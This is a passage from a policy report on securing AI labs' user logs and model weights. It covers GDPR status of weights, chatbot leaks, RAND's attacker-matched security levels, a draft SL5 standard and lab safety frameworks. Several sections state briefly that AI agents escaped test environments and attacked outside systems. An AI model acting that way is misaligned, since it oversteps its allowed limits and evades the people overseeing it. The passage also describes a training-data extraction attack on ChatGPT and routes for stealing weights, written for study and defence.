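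The two sides later agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September 2025, in a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already set aside, so a chat that a US user deleted in July 2025 may still exist. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that this requirement excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and that OpenAI would continue preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts.

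In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. Zaman and Garimella's experiment is a reason to doubt that such a sample is harmless.

Very short retention also creates security risks. Investigators need logs to work out what an intruder did, and a lab that deletes everything after a day can't recognise a fraud carried out over a month. The sensible compromise is probably to keep flagged chats and access records for longer and delete ordinary conversations quickly.

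### When model weights count as personal data

Data-protection law covers weights only if they contain information about people, which they might in some cases. A model can learn some passages of its training data well enough to repeat them, even though it doesn't store the documents as files. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model stopped and produced passages from its training data, some containing real people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

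European regulators have disagreed about whether language models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority held that they do not, so merely keeping a model is not processing under the GDPR, according to gdpr.blog.hu's *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that regulators must decide case by case.

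Under the EDPB's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, through queries. Regulators have to consider every means that the lab or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

How well a lab guards its weights affects whether they legally count as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a model open only to employees may need different testing from a public one. But it also tells regulators to consider unintended disclosure, and notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may not prevent direct extraction of personal data. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the chatbot's filters. On this reading, a lab that wants to call its weights anonymous should be able to show that they would still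 be anonymous after a theft.

The lab has to support its claim with documents, which should ideally cover the attacks it considered, who tested the model and what they found. Resistance to known attacks doesn't show that the model would resist others. If the documents are unconvincing, the regulator can find that the lab has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

If a model's weights are personal data, Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate security for the weights file itself, and the lab would normally have to report its theft within 72 hours. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to them.

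The law has changed since 2024. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopts this approach. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final guidelines will replace the 2014 guidance that the EDPB, in its opinion on AI models, told regulators to use.

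Under this approach, model weights might be personal data for the lab, because it also holds the training text and could match a fragment to a person. They might still be anonymous for a customer who has only the weights. A cloud company that stores the weights on the lab's instructions would be treated like the lab, because the draft applies the client's perspective to such contractors.

The European Commission wanted to write a holder-by-holder test into the GDPR. The governments' compromise text of 21 May 2026 deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). This leaves the matter to regulators and courts for now.

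### Leaks of user data so far

The best-known incidents had ordinary causes.

| Incident | Cause | Data exposed | Regulatory result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | A bug in an open-source library | Titles of other users' chats and some first messages; payment details, without full card numbers, of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window | A €15 million Italian fine that also covered other matters; a court annulled it in 2026 |
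| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A database open to the internet without a password | More than a million log entries, including chats and secret keys | No known penalty for the exposure; Italy blocked the chatbot around the same time over its privacy practices |
| Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats, summer 2025 | Search engines indexed pages that users had created to share a chat | Thousands of ChatGPT conversations and more than 370,000 from Grok | No known penalty |
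| Mixpanel, November 2025 | An intrusion at OpenAI's web analytics supplier | Names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of API customers; no chats | No known penalty; OpenAI dropped the supplier |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | A badly configured cloud database | About 300 million messages, by the finder's estimate | No known penalty |

Chat & Ask AI is a third-party app that passes questions on to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it kept its own copy of the chats. Even a lab that guards its logs perfectly may have no control over such copies.

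Several of these leaks support the case for general rules. The security company Wiz found DeepSeek's database by scanning the company's public internet addresses, and a routine vulnerability assessment should have found it first. The Mixpanel breach came through a supplier, and the general rules require companies to vet their suppliers. But a yearly penetration test would probably have missed the ChatGPT bug, because it depended on a rare coincidence between users' requests. The list also includes only leaks that became public, so we can't tell from it how often skilled intruders copy chats undetected.

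The ChatGPT bug also led to a long legal dispute. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and announced a fine against OpenAI in December 2024. One charge was that OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante of the breach, which affected about 440 Italian users, according to Gupta in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the other charges, including that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages.

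The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It considered only jurisdiction, the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that OpenAI had no European establishment when the bug occurred. OpenAI later set one up in Ireland, and under the GDPR the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead in cross-border cases.

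The court never decided whether OpenAI should have reported the bug. None of the charges that ADVANT Nctm lists was for a breach of Article 32, the GDPR's main security duty, so even a win for the Garante would not have settled how well a chatbot company must protect its logs.

### The FTC inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems.

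On 14 October the FTC sent the two companies civil investigative demands, which compel a company to produce evidence before any lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company.

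The inquiry seems to be mainly about what the agents did to outsiders. The FTC also requested marketing material and privacy policies, which suggests that it wants to compare the labs' promises with their practice, as it does in data-security cases. It had already asked about chat leaks in 2023, when it sent OpenAI a long list of questions, some of them about the March bug. No public result followed.

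### What the law leaves out

Suppose an intruder copies a month of chats and the weights of an unreleased model from a lab. If the chats include Europeans' data, the lab must notify a European regulator within 72 hours. American state laws will protect some of the other users, and the FTC may investigate. The GDPR applies to the weights only if someone could extract personal data from them. Even then, it protects the people whose data is in the training set, not those a thief might harm by using the model.

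The training document contains no information about identifiable people, so data-protection law doesn't cover it. The lab can sue the thief under trade-secret law if it took reasonable measures to keep the document secret. A lab that took no such measures may lose the right to sue, but it owes nothing to anyone else.

Data-security laws can indirectly protect systems that hold no personal data. If a lab requires a physical security key to open user logs, it will probably require one for the rest of its network too. But these laws don't require it to protect research machines that hold no personal data. Extending general data-security law to every lab would give the woman in Ohio most of the protection she lacks. Legislators would still have to decide separately what duty labs owe the public to protect weights and algorithmic insights.

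## The case for security levels matched to the attacker

Supporters of security levels say a lab should first work out which attackers it has to keep out, then choose its locks, training and tests to suit. Data-protection law applies according to the kind of information in a file, so it mostly leaves out model weights and training recipes. A hospital's records and a lab's weights may sit on similar servers behind similar passwords, but a foreign intelligence service might well spend a year and $10 million trying to steal the weights, and it has little reason to spend that on the records.

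The usual legal standard of "reasonable" security leaves each company to decide which attackers to defend against. In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND warned that organisations without a common reference point can reach very different ideas of what robust security takes. RAND considered this acceptable when a company is mainly responsible for its own finances. But a lab that loses its weights may also put the public at risk, so the public has an interest in knowing which attackers the lab can withstand. A regulator can examine a lab's claim that it would probably stop a criminal gang but not an intelligence agency, whereas it learns almost nothing from a statement that the lab takes security seriously.

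Matching protection to the attacker also limits the cost. A lab whose model would interest only hobbyists doesn't need guards and shielded rooms.

### How RAND built the levels

RAND's researchers began by listing the ways in which someone could steal a model, and ended with 38 attack routes in nine categories. An attacker can:

- run unauthorised code on the lab's machines
- steal or guess logins
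- break the system that checks logins
- go around that system, for example through a forgotten second copy of the weights
- exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI software
- eavesdrop, or reach into networks that have no outside connection
- enter the building
- tamper with a supplier's products
- recruit, bribe or blackmail people

RAND listed an attack route if it found a successful real-world example, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts testified to attacks that no public source describes. The routes range from a deceptive email to a military takeover.

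The experts then scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each of the five attacker classes. They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The published scores are a rounded summary of expert opinion. RAND revised them after workshops and disregarded any claim contradicted by a known attack.

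Because a score describes one operation, it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

RAND used the scores to help place each safeguard in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks, meaning the route scored above 1 for them. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a lab that worries only about criminals can ignore those eight. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

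Experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on break-ins to buildings, tampering by suppliers and the recruitment of staff, partly because few researchers study these attacks in public. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024. In a proposal, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects AI models to make poorly funded attackers more dangerous. If one hacker with AI agents can do what used to take ten professionals, an attacker with an OC2 budget can run an OC3 operation, and a lab that relied on the old scores would have too little protection. Somebody therefore has to keep revising the levels.

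### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives the main additions in RAND's 2024 version.

| Level and intended attacker | Protection of the weights | Staff | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs | Encryption where possible; access logs; multi-factor authentication | Basic security training for new employees | Internal reviews |
| SL2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; a record of every copy; physical security keys for sensitive work | Periodic compulsory training for everyone; drills that identify people who ignore the rules | Compulsory external reviews; rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
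| SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders | A few dedicated machines; software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive steps | An insider threat programme; a way to report risks; notice that the lab monitors work with the weights | Continuous penetration tests, including of buildings; an elite outside team that sees the design and code |
| SL4: standard state operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data; chips that keep the weights sealed off while in use | Occasional integrity tests of employees; vetting of investors | Staged attempts to steal the weights; compliance with the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services |
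| SL5: the top operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; very few trusted suppliers | Protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. A company can therefore train all its staff every year, pass an outside review and still have no real defence against an engineer who tries to sell the weights.

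RAND also raises the number of independent layers of defence, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker could beat any one layer 30% of the time, two layers would let through 9% of attacks, four less than 1%, and eight about one in 15,000. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator could switch off all eight, they would protect no better than a single layer.

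A lab cannot make up for a gap in one place by spending more elsewhere. Strong software security does not protect the weights if a second copy is on a poorly guarded test machine. A lab's security level is therefore the level of its least protected route of attack, so a lab with SL4 software security and SL2 physical security is at SL2 overall.

Some steps are urgent at every security level above the most basic. In its announcement of the 2024 report, RAND recommended that labs keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, harden the software that reads them, hire outside attackers to test their defences and start insider threat programmes. It said that labs had not widely adopted any of its priority measures, and that all were feasible within a year.

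RAND called its security levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and left open which level any particular model needs.

A legislature that wanted to use security levels would have to add a rule linking a model's capabilities to a level and name someone to check the result. Several labs have written such links into their own safety frameworks.

### SL3 as a list of controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) develops one security level into something closer to a standard. It sets out 262 controls against 31 attack routes that organised criminals and insiders could feasibly use, and RAND expects that a lab can phase them in within six to 12 months.

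RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, published by the standards agency NIST. Many of the catalogue's controls contain blanks. Control PS-3, for example, requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access and to screen them again at intervals the organisation chooses. An overlay is a document that fills in such blanks for a particular use. Once an overlay sets the interval at 18 months, an auditor can check the personnel files against it.

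The catalogue already covers the four duties that general data-security law imposes. Its training controls require security training when people start and at set intervals afterwards, extra training for certain jobs, and a record of what each person has completed. Other controls require a written security plan, assessments of whether the controls work, and penetration tests. Nearly every group of controls starts by requiring a written policy that is regularly reviewed. A lab that follows the catalogue would therefore produce much the same documentation as a mortgage lender does under the Safeguards Rule.

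Testing and training at an AI lab would differ a great deal from a lender's. A lender's yearly test may involve a small firm probing its website for a week. RAND's 2024 list for security level 3 (SL3) includes continuous testing by a well-funded outside team that has the system's design and code and must also test what a dishonest employee could do. Staff also have to be taught that the lab monitors how they use the weights, which may deter some thefts. A lesson on fake login pages does not address theft by an employee who already has a valid login.

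Frontier labs may be able to reach SL3. The Financial Times cited two unnamed people who placed them at or just below that level, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, though Reuters could not verify the report.

### The draft standard for SL5

Protection against the most capable states is much further off. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical members include security engineers from the labs. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting systems. The goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, expects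 that on the present path AI will be automating AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

The draft assumes a lab whose models do most of its research. Such a lab would get less of its value from serving customers and more from using its best model internally, so it could disconnect that model from the internet and still operate, unlike a company that depends on chatbot subscriptions.

The lab would build a network with no outside connection. This network would contain one or more weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the machines that read the weights directly. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed could run in an enclave, and nobody could write programs there interactively. Researchers and AI models would run their experiments in confined machines outside the enclaves. Each enclave would occupy a single site, but the wider network could link several.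 Every link between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one contains a flaw.

The rooms follow US government rules for handling intelligence secrets. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows except where safety codes require them, shielding against radio signals, and double doors that control entry. Nobody may bring in a wireless device. The AI chips must keep the weights hidden even from the computer that hosts them, which current commercial chips don't fully do. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a lab that waits until it needs SL5 won't have them in time.

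An attacker could hide harmful examples in training data, so the draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires the lab to hold and screen all outside data before letting it in. But the draft also acknowledges that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

### The people inside

A shielded room doesn't protect against a spy who works in it, so the draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the protected models and the systems that guard them.

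| Tier | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long background questionnaire; for SenL-1, a new check every 18 months | A confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same questionnaire | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person approval |
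| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | Also interviews; a new check every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

The questionnaire is modeled on the SF-86, the form that applicants for US security clearances fill in, but the company may check the answers only against sources it can lawfully use. Monitoring also increases with the tier, from periodic criminal-record checks and account reviews at the bottom to close observation of everything a custodian does on the most restricted systems at the top. A team from the security, legal and personnel departments looks for warning signs and can have someone's access suspended. In its notes on the underlying control, NIST reports compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as continuing conflicts with colleagues, but adds that using personnel records this way raises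 privacy concerns.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, one of them a custodian, must also approve important operations on the weights, so an attacker who recruits one person still needs a second. NIST suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. If 30 custodians were paired at random, a spy would have a 1 in 29 chance of working with any particular accomplice on a given shift.

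Much of the draft's personnel section is about compensating for vetting that may not be sufficient. The draft calls this vetting the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but lists as an open question whether private vetting is enough for SL5. A company can interview referees and search court records, but it can't search intelligence files, so it could miss a foreign agent whose references are all in order. The draft suggests that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

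The government may offer some of that help. According to Just Security, a June 2026 US national security memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. The draft doesn't settle how to give foreign employees an equivalent check, or how much monitoring California and Illinois law allows.

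### A limit on outgoing data

One SL5 measure works even if the vetting fails. A weights file is enormous, while most of what researchers need from a model is short. If the hardware at the enclave's boundary can send out only a trickle of data, a thief on the network needs a long time to copy the file, even if nobody notices. The time t depends on the number of parameters N, the bits used to store each one b, and the outgoing rate R:

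t = N × b / R

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte (eight bits) each, is a file of 8 trillion bits. Stealing it would take about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

A thief who used the whole connection for three months would block all legitimate work, and someone would presumably investigate. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid notice would need about two and a half years, and by then the model might be well behind the frontier. But a thief could halve the transfer time by first shrinking the file, storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight, with some loss of quality.

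A connection of one megabit a second can carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second. That may suit a research group, but a popular chatbot needs much more. Models that do research also produce large amounts of intermediate text, so the draft suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers and summarising results inside the enclave. Training one model across several sites would be harder, because the sites would have to exchange large updates on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may be infeasible.

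The experts in RAND's 2024 report argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The supporters' case is stronger when the model is large and few people use its output, because the model file is then much larger than the legitimate traffic. Where it is not, the draft says that a lab needs other controls.

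The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, which is why the draft also needs guards and two-person rules. It doesn't protect small files either. A 20-page description of a training method, at about 50,000 characters, would cross the boundary in less than half a second. A million chats of 10,000 characters each would take about 22 hours. The limit also doesn't stop an attacker from sending poisoned data in.

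A security boundary also can't prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, because the boundary lets those answers through. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and that governments may need broader policies.

### Levels for know-how

The half-second leak is why RAND wrote a separate set of levels for algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack routes, and the experts they consulted rated the human ones as highly feasible for every class of attacker. A lab can't confine what its researchers know to a few enclaves, as it can with its weights.

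The main proposed safeguard is compartmentalisation, which means that each team learns only what it needs for its own work. The people who filter training data might know their own methods but not those used in later stages of training, so a bribed employee could sell only one part of the process. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, and strict compartments would prevent some of that.

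The first two security levels for protecting insights require ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, a divided network and an insider threat programme. At the top two levels, the lab would restrict researchers' travel and communication, use government-standard vetting and house teams in separate shielded rooms. According to the paper, these measures would probably disrupt work more than the equivalent protection for weights, because they affect conversations and documents throughout the day.

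A lab can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. Some overlap is unavoidable, since stolen weights can reveal part of the method behind them. Neither set of levels covers user logs. A lab could meet SL5 for an unreleased model while keeping millions of people's chats on an ordinary internet-facing system, so the levels would have to supplement general data-security law rather than replace it.

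### Can a lab keep out a determined state?

Sceptics say that no organisation can use a file every day and keep it from a state determined to steal it. They can point to RAND's own list of victims, which includes US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, whose enrichment plant at Natanz was not even connected to the internet. Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 thought that no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation, while others thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker. RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible".

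RAND has since become more optimistic about running finished models at SL5. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a site for this purpose and says that builders could start today with proven technology. The design uses devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. But the site has limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. Nobody has shown that such a site would survive a real attack, and RAND still calls for detailed design and prototypes. MATS, an AI safety research programme, reports that the SL5 group is building mock data centres with the labs.

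The sceptics are probably right for now about models that serve the public over the internet, but their argument is weaker for models that a lab uses only internally. The attackers at Natanz only had to get a small program in, whereas someone stealing model weights has to get terabytes out.

Protection is useful even when it is imperfect. A leading cyber power can run only a few OC5 operations, so if a lab stops every OC4 operation, that state must give up another top target to attack the lab. Delaying a theft also has some value, because a model loses its lead as newer ones appear.

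### Do levels measure security or paperwork?

A different criticism is that the levels measure a lab's policies rather than its security. RAND defines each level by a result, such as probably stopping a criminal syndicate, but a lab shows it has reached a level mainly by pointing to a list of measures. Nobody has published data showing that companies with the SL3 measures lose fewer files than companies with the SL2 measures. RAND's experts also agreed more readily on which measures to include than on which contribute most to security. A lab could therefore adopt nearly every measure on the list and still omit the most important one.

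The draft SL5 standard lets the lab's security chief certify that the lab's rooms meet the rules, but leaves open whether this offers meaningful assurance compared with government approval. Evidence from general data-security law gives little reason to trust such declarations, since New York had to rewrite its yearly certificate to make firms admit material failures.

Supporters can answer that some of the measures can be physically tested. An engineer can connect a test machine to an enclave and measure how fast data comes out, rather than rely on the written policy. RAND's SL4 list also requires staged attempts to steal the weights. If an attempt succeeds, the lab learns of a weakness that a checklist might have missed.

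Such tests become less convincing as the attacker becomes stronger. A lab could imitate an OC3 attack, but it could not reproduce the staff and secret techniques behind an OC5 one. RAND's definitions reflect this limit. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to". A law that required SL3 could rely largely on realistic tests, but one that required SL5 would have to rely on the judgement of people who know how states attack, most of whom work for governments.

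## The case for letting developers set their own measures

Labs that want to choose their own safeguards argue mainly that they know their systems best. Their engineers know which machines read the weights and which research tools would stop working if the network were split. An inspector could take months to learn this, and the lab might have rebuilt much of the system by then.

After its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. A regulator could have ordered the pause, but it would have struggled to judge which experiments were safe to restart.

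The labs also argue that threats change faster than rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between February and July 2026. HHS, meanwhile, postponed its revision of the HIPAA Security Rule to 2027.

Finally, the labs want safeguards to rise with a model's abilities. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does more damage if it leaks, and it probably attracts more skilled thieves. A weaker model can have lighter protection, so its researchers can work quickly. Most of the labs' frameworks base safeguards on what the model can do, whereas RAND bases its levels on the attacker. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

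People who want developers to set their own measures may still favor some regulation. In the May 2026 edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic asked for a "regulatory ladder" with requirements that grow with the risk. It suggested that the most advanced models might eventually need oversight similar to that of nuclear power.

### Five frameworks compared

Labs revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

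| Lab and version | What triggers stronger security | Attackers the lab aims to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate the work of large research teams | Most attackers, but not states that single the company out |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | No fixed class; the framework lists controls instead |
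| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Those that RAND's SL2 covers in most cases; SL3 or SL4 for AI research |
| Meta, version 1.1, February 2025 | Ability to enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | No fixed class |
| xAI, August 2025 | A general standard, not tied to one ability | Motivated attackers without a state behind them |

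The companies use similar terms for quite different commitments. Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon, and RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders. DeepMind reserved SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary state operations, for models that could automate AI research. It recommended these levels for the whole field, arguing that one lab's security achieves much less if its rivals don't match it.

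Meta promised to restrict access to its most dangerous category of model to a small number of experts, and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company could keep that promise with modest security if stronger security would cost too much.

OpenAI's framework came closest to a conventional list of controls. A model with High capability needed layered defences, access limited to what each job required, and regular outside audits. For a Critical model, OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified safeguards that met a higher standard.

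The frameworks contain little about staff training. Anthropic's closest equivalent to New York's yearly training duty is a line in a non-binding plan from October 2024, a proposal to educate employees about insider risk and encourage them to report it.

### How ASL-3 works

Anthropic's third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, is the best documented of these security commitments. It combines a deployment standard, which makes the model harder to misuse, with a security standard, which protects the weights from theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company prepared both standards before any model clearly needed them. Anthropic put them into force on 22 May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require ASL-3, though it had not established that it was.

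Under the October 2024 plan, engineers have no standing access to systems that hold the weights. To work on one, an engineer presses a physical security key, types in a reason and waits for a colleague to approve. She then gets only the permissions the job requires, for a limited time. Most of her colleagues never have to request access, because their research tools let them use the model without direct access to the weights.

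Under Anthropic's security plan, employees' laptops run only software that the company has approved. An employee who looks for model weights without authorization may find a fake set that Anthropic planted to catch intruders, and opening it sets off an alarm. The plan also included outside teams that simulate attacks by dishonest employees, and sweeps of the offices for listening devices. When Anthropic activated the plan, it said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including an early version of a limit on outgoing data.

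Anthropic also specified fairly precisely which attackers these controls should stop. ASL-3 covers activists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

Until May 2025, the only insiders the policy excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. On 14 May, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, defined as those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The engineer with the security key is therefore outside the scope of the standard, although she is one of the people best placed to steal the weights.

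Anthropic called its change to ASL-3 a minor revision, but it made the standard narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for an Anthropic engineer, and nothing suggests that the company switched off any controls, but it withdrew its assurance that those controls would be enough. A narrow promise that a company can keep is arguably more useful to the public than a broad one it can't. Still, Anthropic made the change a week before the promise took effect, which invites suspicion about its reasons.

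### What Anthropic kept and dropped in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It required at least a future ASL-4 security standard, intended to protect the weights from states, for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research.

Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced this with one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do but says it can't commit to alone. The table summarises the security parts of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the two lists.

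| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to design new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
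| Automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Experimental security projects; central records of AI development, which AI searches for threats | Security roughly at SL4; controls that bind even the chief executive |

Anthropic kept its existing protections but dropped the requirement to reach security that could withstand state attackers before going further. It now lists that standard as one for the industry as a whole.

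Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses to build better defences while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) more bluntly described the change as a rollback of Anthropic's commitment to pause.

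The argument is more persuasive for pausing training than for tightening security. A lab that stops training gives up its position, whereas one that protects its weights better spends money and loses time but can keep working. Very strict security does slow research, though, and a lab that had to reach SL4 before its next training run might in effect have to pause. Theft also complicates the argument, because a lab that stays ahead with poorly protected weights could lose its lead if they are stolen.

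Anthropic has kept part of its old commitment. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic itself decides whether this condition is met.

Version 3.4 is stronger on reporting than on security. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its safeguards and any notable departures from what it last said. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation.

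Anthropic also commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but this checks whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether they worked. It is therefore a weaker check than a Type 2 SOC 2 report. A full outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the research-automation threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can ask for a review at other times.

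### Goals with dates

The roadmap gives outsiders something more definite to check. In the version online in late November 2026, Anthropic's main security goal was to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic also wanted to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by employees and other AI systems. In October it had added the physical security of its data centres to the roadmap because it was building more of its own.

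Another of Anthropic's goals was to find out what working under extreme security would be like. It set a deadline of 15 May 2026 for the first phase, then moved it to 30 September so that the people working on it could speed up ordinary security hardening. In October it reported that it had broadly succeeded. It had built a prototype of a research environment cut off from outside networks and measured how much this reduced productivity, but had not focused on the physical security such an environment would need.

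Supporters of self-regulation would probably defend that delay. The company judged that fixing many ordinary weaknesses would reduce risk more than finishing an experiment, and a fixed legal deadline might have forced it to finish the experiment instead. However, Anthropic also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends SL4 for the industry once models reach that point, which could be months before the July deadline for its own improvements. In the same roadmap, it says it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

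### The security drives of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI did more in 2026 than their frameworks required. The fullest account is *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August after its models broke into outside systems during tests.

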